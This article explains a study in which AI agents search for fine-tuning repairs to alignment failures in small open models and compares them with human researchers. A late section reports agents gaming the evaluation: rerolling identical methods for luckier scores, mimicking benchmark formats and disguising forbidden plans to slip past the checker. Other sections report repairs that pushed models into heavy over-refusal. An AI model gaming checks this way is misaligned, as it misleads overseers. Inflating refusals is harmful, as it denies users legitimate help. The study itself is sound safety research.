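The rules ban benchmark data, as well as training answers written by the agent or by any larger model. Without the second ban, an agent could have taught the small model to imitate Claude. Most repairs combined public datasets, text built from templates and the target model's own outputs.

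The agents can see which benchmarks count towards the score and how well the target model does on each, but not the test questions.

### The closed-gap score

A benchmark score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. For each benchmark $b$, Chen and colleagues compute the share of the gap to a perfect score that the repair closes:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}.$$

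Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the overall score is the geometric mean of their shares, $(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_n)^{1/n}$.

Suppose a model scores 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 on three benchmarks, and a repair raises them to 0.70, 0.80 and 0.70. The repair closes 50%, 60% and 25% of the three gaps, and the geometric mean is 42%. If the third score had stayed at 0.60, the overall score would be zero, although an ordinary average would be 37%. An agent therefore can't score well by fixing two benchmarks and ignoring the third.

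Each repair must also pass a capability check with 300 questions from MMLU, 200 maths problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions on matters such as length and format. The program rejects a repair if its 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lies entirely below the original model's.

A hidden benchmark measures the same failure with different material. Nobody tells the agents which benchmark it is, and the operating system prevents them from reading its files.

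The last test is an audit with Petri, an open-source tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invents a scenario meant to provoke the failure and talks to the repaired model for one, three or five turns. Claude then grades the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10.

### Results on the ten failures

The table shows the best repair for each failure. The percentages come from the first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The last column gives the larger model on which the researchers later tried a winning method.

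| Failure | Target behaviour | Target model | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Deception | Stating a known falsehood under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | Gemma-2-9B |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | 67% | Olmo-3-7B |
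| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the text | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | Phi-4 14B |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | Phi-4-mini | 57% | Phi-4 14B |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | Phi-4 14B |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | Phi-4 14B |
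| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | Qwen3.5-4B |

The top-ranked repair also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Some of these tests were harder than others. For prompt injection, the hidden benchmark requires the model to use software tools, unlike the other benchmarks. For power seeking, it consists of unseen games from a benchmark that the agents were already optimising.

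The gains also appeared when the researchers repeated the same training method on each of several models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, which is evidence that the method transfers. None of these models had more than about 14 billion parameters.

In the audits, the repaired models did better than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length, but the gains varied a lot. In three-turn audits, the best repair for prompt injection lowered the average grade from 8.7 to 2.1, while the best repair for deception lowered it only from 7.5 to 5.7. The deception repair therefore moved the grade about 28% of the way to a perfect 1, although it had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks.

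For these two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited lower-ranked repairs. A mid-ranked repair for deception scored 5.4, about the same as the winner, and one near the bottom scored 8.1, worse than no repair. For prompt injection, the mid-ranked repair scored 2.5. Most of the improvement in audits therefore came from reaching the middle of the ranking. With only four repairs audited per failure, it isn't clear whether further benchmark gains stop helping or only help less.

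### What the capability check lets through

IFEval scores fell after all ten repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The reward-hacking repair also lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points. All ten repairs passed the capability check because the program accepts a repair when the confidence intervals before and after it overlap, and these intervals are wide with only 200 questions. A drop from 75% to 64%, for example, would pass because the intervals are roughly 69% to 81% and 57% to 71%.

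Each fall is within the margin of error, but ten falls out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic nevertheless wrote in its summary of the study that the fixes did not degrade capabilities. The later version of the paper describes the repairs more cautiously as "largely preserving" general capability. Anyone who wanted to use one of these models would need to test instruction following on far more than 200 prompts.

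### Which repairs won

The agents usually settled on one kind of training for each failure, generally the one that dominates the published research.

For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed repairs trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. A sycophantic model may correctly answer that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 7, but agree with a user who says they think it is 14. The repair saves the answer the model gives without the user's opinion and trains the model to give the same answer when the opinion is included.

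The winning version also steered the model away from sycophancy while it wrote the training answers. It then used a KL term to train the unsteered model to match the steered model's probabilities for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues tested how much these additions mattered by repeating the search with restrictions:

| What the agents could use | Gap closed by the best repair |
|---|---|
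| SFT on public data | 6.0% |
| SFT on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| SFT on any permitted data, plus a KL term | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

For this failure, the choice of training objective mattered much more than the choice of data. Matching probabilities gives the model more information than imitating a single sampled answer, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers ran each search only once, so the small gap between the first two rows may be noise.

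For power seeking, 95% of the repairs used preference training, mostly DPO. In a hypothetical training pair, a text adventure character could ask a guard for a key in the preferred response and poison the guard to get it in the rejected one.

The jailbreak repairs combined safety fine-tuning with weight edits along a refusal direction. Earlier research found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. The weight edits resemble Han and Takahashi's safety adapter. Partway through the search, the agents switched the fine-tuning from SFT to preference training because preference training scored better.

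Training a model to ignore pressure could also teach it to contradict whatever the user adds or to ignore ordinary instructions, and the agents had to avoid this. The winning repair for deception therefore used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. If a passage gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model learned to correct the error and continue from the truth. If the passage gave Canberra, the model learned to continue without objecting. Other examples taught it to keep following harmless requests about format. The dataset had 2,000 to 2,600 examples, with targets based on the model's own answers.

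### Optimising against a single benchmark

To test whether the agents needed several benchmarks, the researchers scored one search for a prompt injection fix on Open Prompt Injection alone. The winning fix closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the agents had not optimised for, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so the model got worse on the second.

But the same repair closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the main study's hidden benchmark for prompt injection, according to Chen and colleagues. Anyone who had checked only that benchmark would have concluded that the repair generalised well. This weakens the main result somewhat, since each of the ten repairs was tested on just one hidden benchmark. The audits and the other benchmarks in each search provide some additional protection.

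The result was clearer in a larger experiment on jailbreaks, where three teams of eight agents each optimised a different benchmark. Each team made good progress on its own benchmark, but its winning repair changed the score by less than 0.03 on average on three benchmarks that the team had not used.

Scoring repairs on a single refusal benchmark also encouraged the agents to make the model refuse more. In the team that used HarmBench, repairs that failed a separate check for over-refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. The most extreme repair in the whole jailbreak experiment left the model answering only 6% of harmless requests.

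### Comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose repairs under the same rules. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven failures. The study's team implemented each idea and ran the training three times.

The agents' best repair beat the best human idea on all seven failures. The results were closest for deception, where the best human idea closed 68% of the gap and the agents' repair closed 82%. The best human ideas, including those that failed the capability check, closed 23% for power seeking, 15% for prompt injection, 12% for sycophancy and 10% for jailbreaks. For reward hacking and social bias, every human idea scored zero. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours.

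This comparison favours the agents because they could try again more than a hundred times, while the humans never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. An idea that improved two benchmarks a lot but left the third unchanged would get zero. The researchers don't treat the result as a direct contest between humans and AI.

Picking the best of many attempts also inflates the winner's score. If 150 repairs were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. On deception, Anthropic compares an average of 85% for the agents with 20% for the humans, but the agents' average covers only the winners of several searches, while the humans' covers all six of their ideas. The hidden benchmarks and audits are better evidence that the agents' repairs work.

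The cost comparison is more convincing. An agent costs about $4 an hour, so running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960, not counting the GPUs. A single human idea could cost $1,200 at $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference across 30 runs with such an idea and 30 without.

### When the same training helps one failure and worsens another

Each search in the main study measured only one type of failure, so a repair for sycophancy could have made the model more deceptive without anyone noticing. Experiments on consistency training suggest this concern is realistic.

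Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to different versions of a prompt. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) save a model's answer to a plain prompt and train it to give the same answer when the prompt also contains a user's wrong opinion or a jailbreak. A variant trains the model to match its internal activations across the two prompts instead of its answers. Both methods made Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic and harder to jailbreak. The agents' repairs for sycophancy are closely related to consistency training.

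*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven kinds of consistency training on 108 model organisms, each with one planted failure. The table shows the average change in failure rate, in percentage points, for the two methods that Irpan and colleagues used.

| Planted failure | Matching answers | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
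| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The 18.8-point rise in sycophancy was statistically reliable, unlike the 10-point rise. Africa and Mani attribute the contrast with the earlier results to the models' starting points. Irpan and colleagues began with models that usually gave sound answers to plain prompts. The sycophantic model organisms often gave bad answers even to plain prompts, and the training copied those answers.

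Methods that select answers for consistency can amplify a habit in another way. Suppose a model gives in to the user in 70% of its answers, and training keeps only pairs of answers that agree with each other. The model gives in both times in 49% of pairs and holds firm both times in 9%, so 84% of the kept pairs are sycophantic. Starting from 30%, only 16% would be. In the experiments, training on single unselected answers did not increase sycophancy, which supports this explanation. That training reduced reward hacking about as often as the selective methods did, so selection can't explain that improvement.

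Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in Llama base models but hardly changed in the chat versions, so the risk is smaller for most people who repair chat models. Each model organism had only one planted failure, so these results don't directly show one repair causing another failure. The closest evidence comes from a test of harmful requests unrelated to the planted failures, where average scores for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113 out of 1, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Part of the rise could reflect more coherent answers, since the test gives low scores to useless answers as well as to refusals. Africa and Mani recommend red-teaming a model again after consistency training.

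### Repairing ten failures at once

Citing this risk, Chen and colleagues ran two searches, one on GLM-4-32B and one on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Each search scored ten kinds of behaviour together. The set of behaviours differed from the original ten and included help with self-harm, sexual content and emotional reliance. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, with eight GPUs apiece, and every attempt went through 548 audit conversations.

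The researchers scored each repair by taking the geometric mean of the percentage of the gap closed on the behaviours that improved, then multiplying it by the share of the ten behaviours that improved. They did this because an ordinary geometric mean would give zero to any repair that left one behaviour unchanged, even if the model had already been nearly safe on it. Closing 20% of the gap on all ten behaviours gives a score of 20, and so does closing 40% on only five.

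They also rejected repairs that:

- made any of the ten behaviours significantly worse
- made the model refuse harmless requests more often
- made it more likely to mention that it was being tested
- made its text incoherent, since a judge has nothing harmful to find in nonsense
- failed the capability check

The check for awareness of testing can catch only awareness that the model expresses in its answers.

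The best accepted repair scored 21.6 on the 32-billion-parameter model and 38.7 on the larger one. Average audit grades fell from 6.20 to 4.92 and from 6.54 to 4.30, respectively. Conflicts between the ten behaviours were mostly small. More than a third of the attempts on the smaller model and more than half of those on the larger one improved all ten. Help with harmful activities got worse most often, in 135 of 340 attempts on the smaller model, but almost never significantly.

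The repairs conflicted mainly with helpfulness. Of the 73 attempts that the researchers rejected on the smaller model, 69 increased over-refusal. One of these scored 48.0, more than twice the score of the accepted repair. It closed 64.5% of the gap on sycophancy and 43.2% on help with harmful activities, while the accepted repair closed 16.7% and 9.4%. Every repair that scored between these two also failed the over-refusal check.

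Both accepted winners only just passed that check, and their average over-refusal grades were slightly worse than the original models'. The agents had hundreds of attempts to find repairs that barely stayed within the limit, so a fresh test might show a small increase in refusals. The researchers also report no hidden benchmark for these two searches, which makes the evidence weaker than for the single-failure repairs.

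A similar search used Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is not open-weight. The best repair used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap on the audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

### Cheating by the agents

An automatic check of all 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted a method it had already tried, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the checker. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39, a lucky repeat, ranked in the top three for the alignment failure it targeted, and none was reported as a repair.

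The check relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, where they often stated their intentions openly. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating but warns that this may not hold for future models.

### Errors that a benchmark doesn't reveal

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that AI agents could produce safety research that looks convincing but contains serious errors, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. They are most concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training on human approval would tend to leave the mistakes that human reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that humans wouldn't, and copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes as each other.

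In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues replied that their study avoids this problem because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". This answers part of the argument well. It takes no subtle judgement to see that a score rose from 0.4 to 0.7, and the hidden tests make it hard for an agent to produce such a rise by accident or by cheating.

It doesn't settle whether the benchmark measures what people care about. Bowkis and colleagues count that as one of the hard judgements, along with deciding how much a set of related results proves. In the study's second search for a sycophancy repair, for example, the agents could submit only ideas that a judge model considered surprising. The winner closed 34% of the gap on the benchmarks, compared with 23% for ordinary repairs at a similar stage, but it did worse in the audit, where it barely beat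 the untrained model.

The audit exposed that mistake because it tested sycophancy differently. But the agents, the checker that approved their code, and the auditor and judge in Petri were all Claude models, so they may miss the same problems. Using judge models from other developers and having people read samples of the audit conversations would reduce this risk.

The study also did not cover failures too rare or too new to have a benchmark, because the agents would have had nothing to optimise. The capability check covered only general knowledge, maths and following instructions. The researchers did not test whether the repairs survive extensive RL on other tasks. Later harmless training weakened most of the repairs to the hint-following models, so high scores right after a 30-minute repair are weak evidence of how the model will behave after other people train it further.
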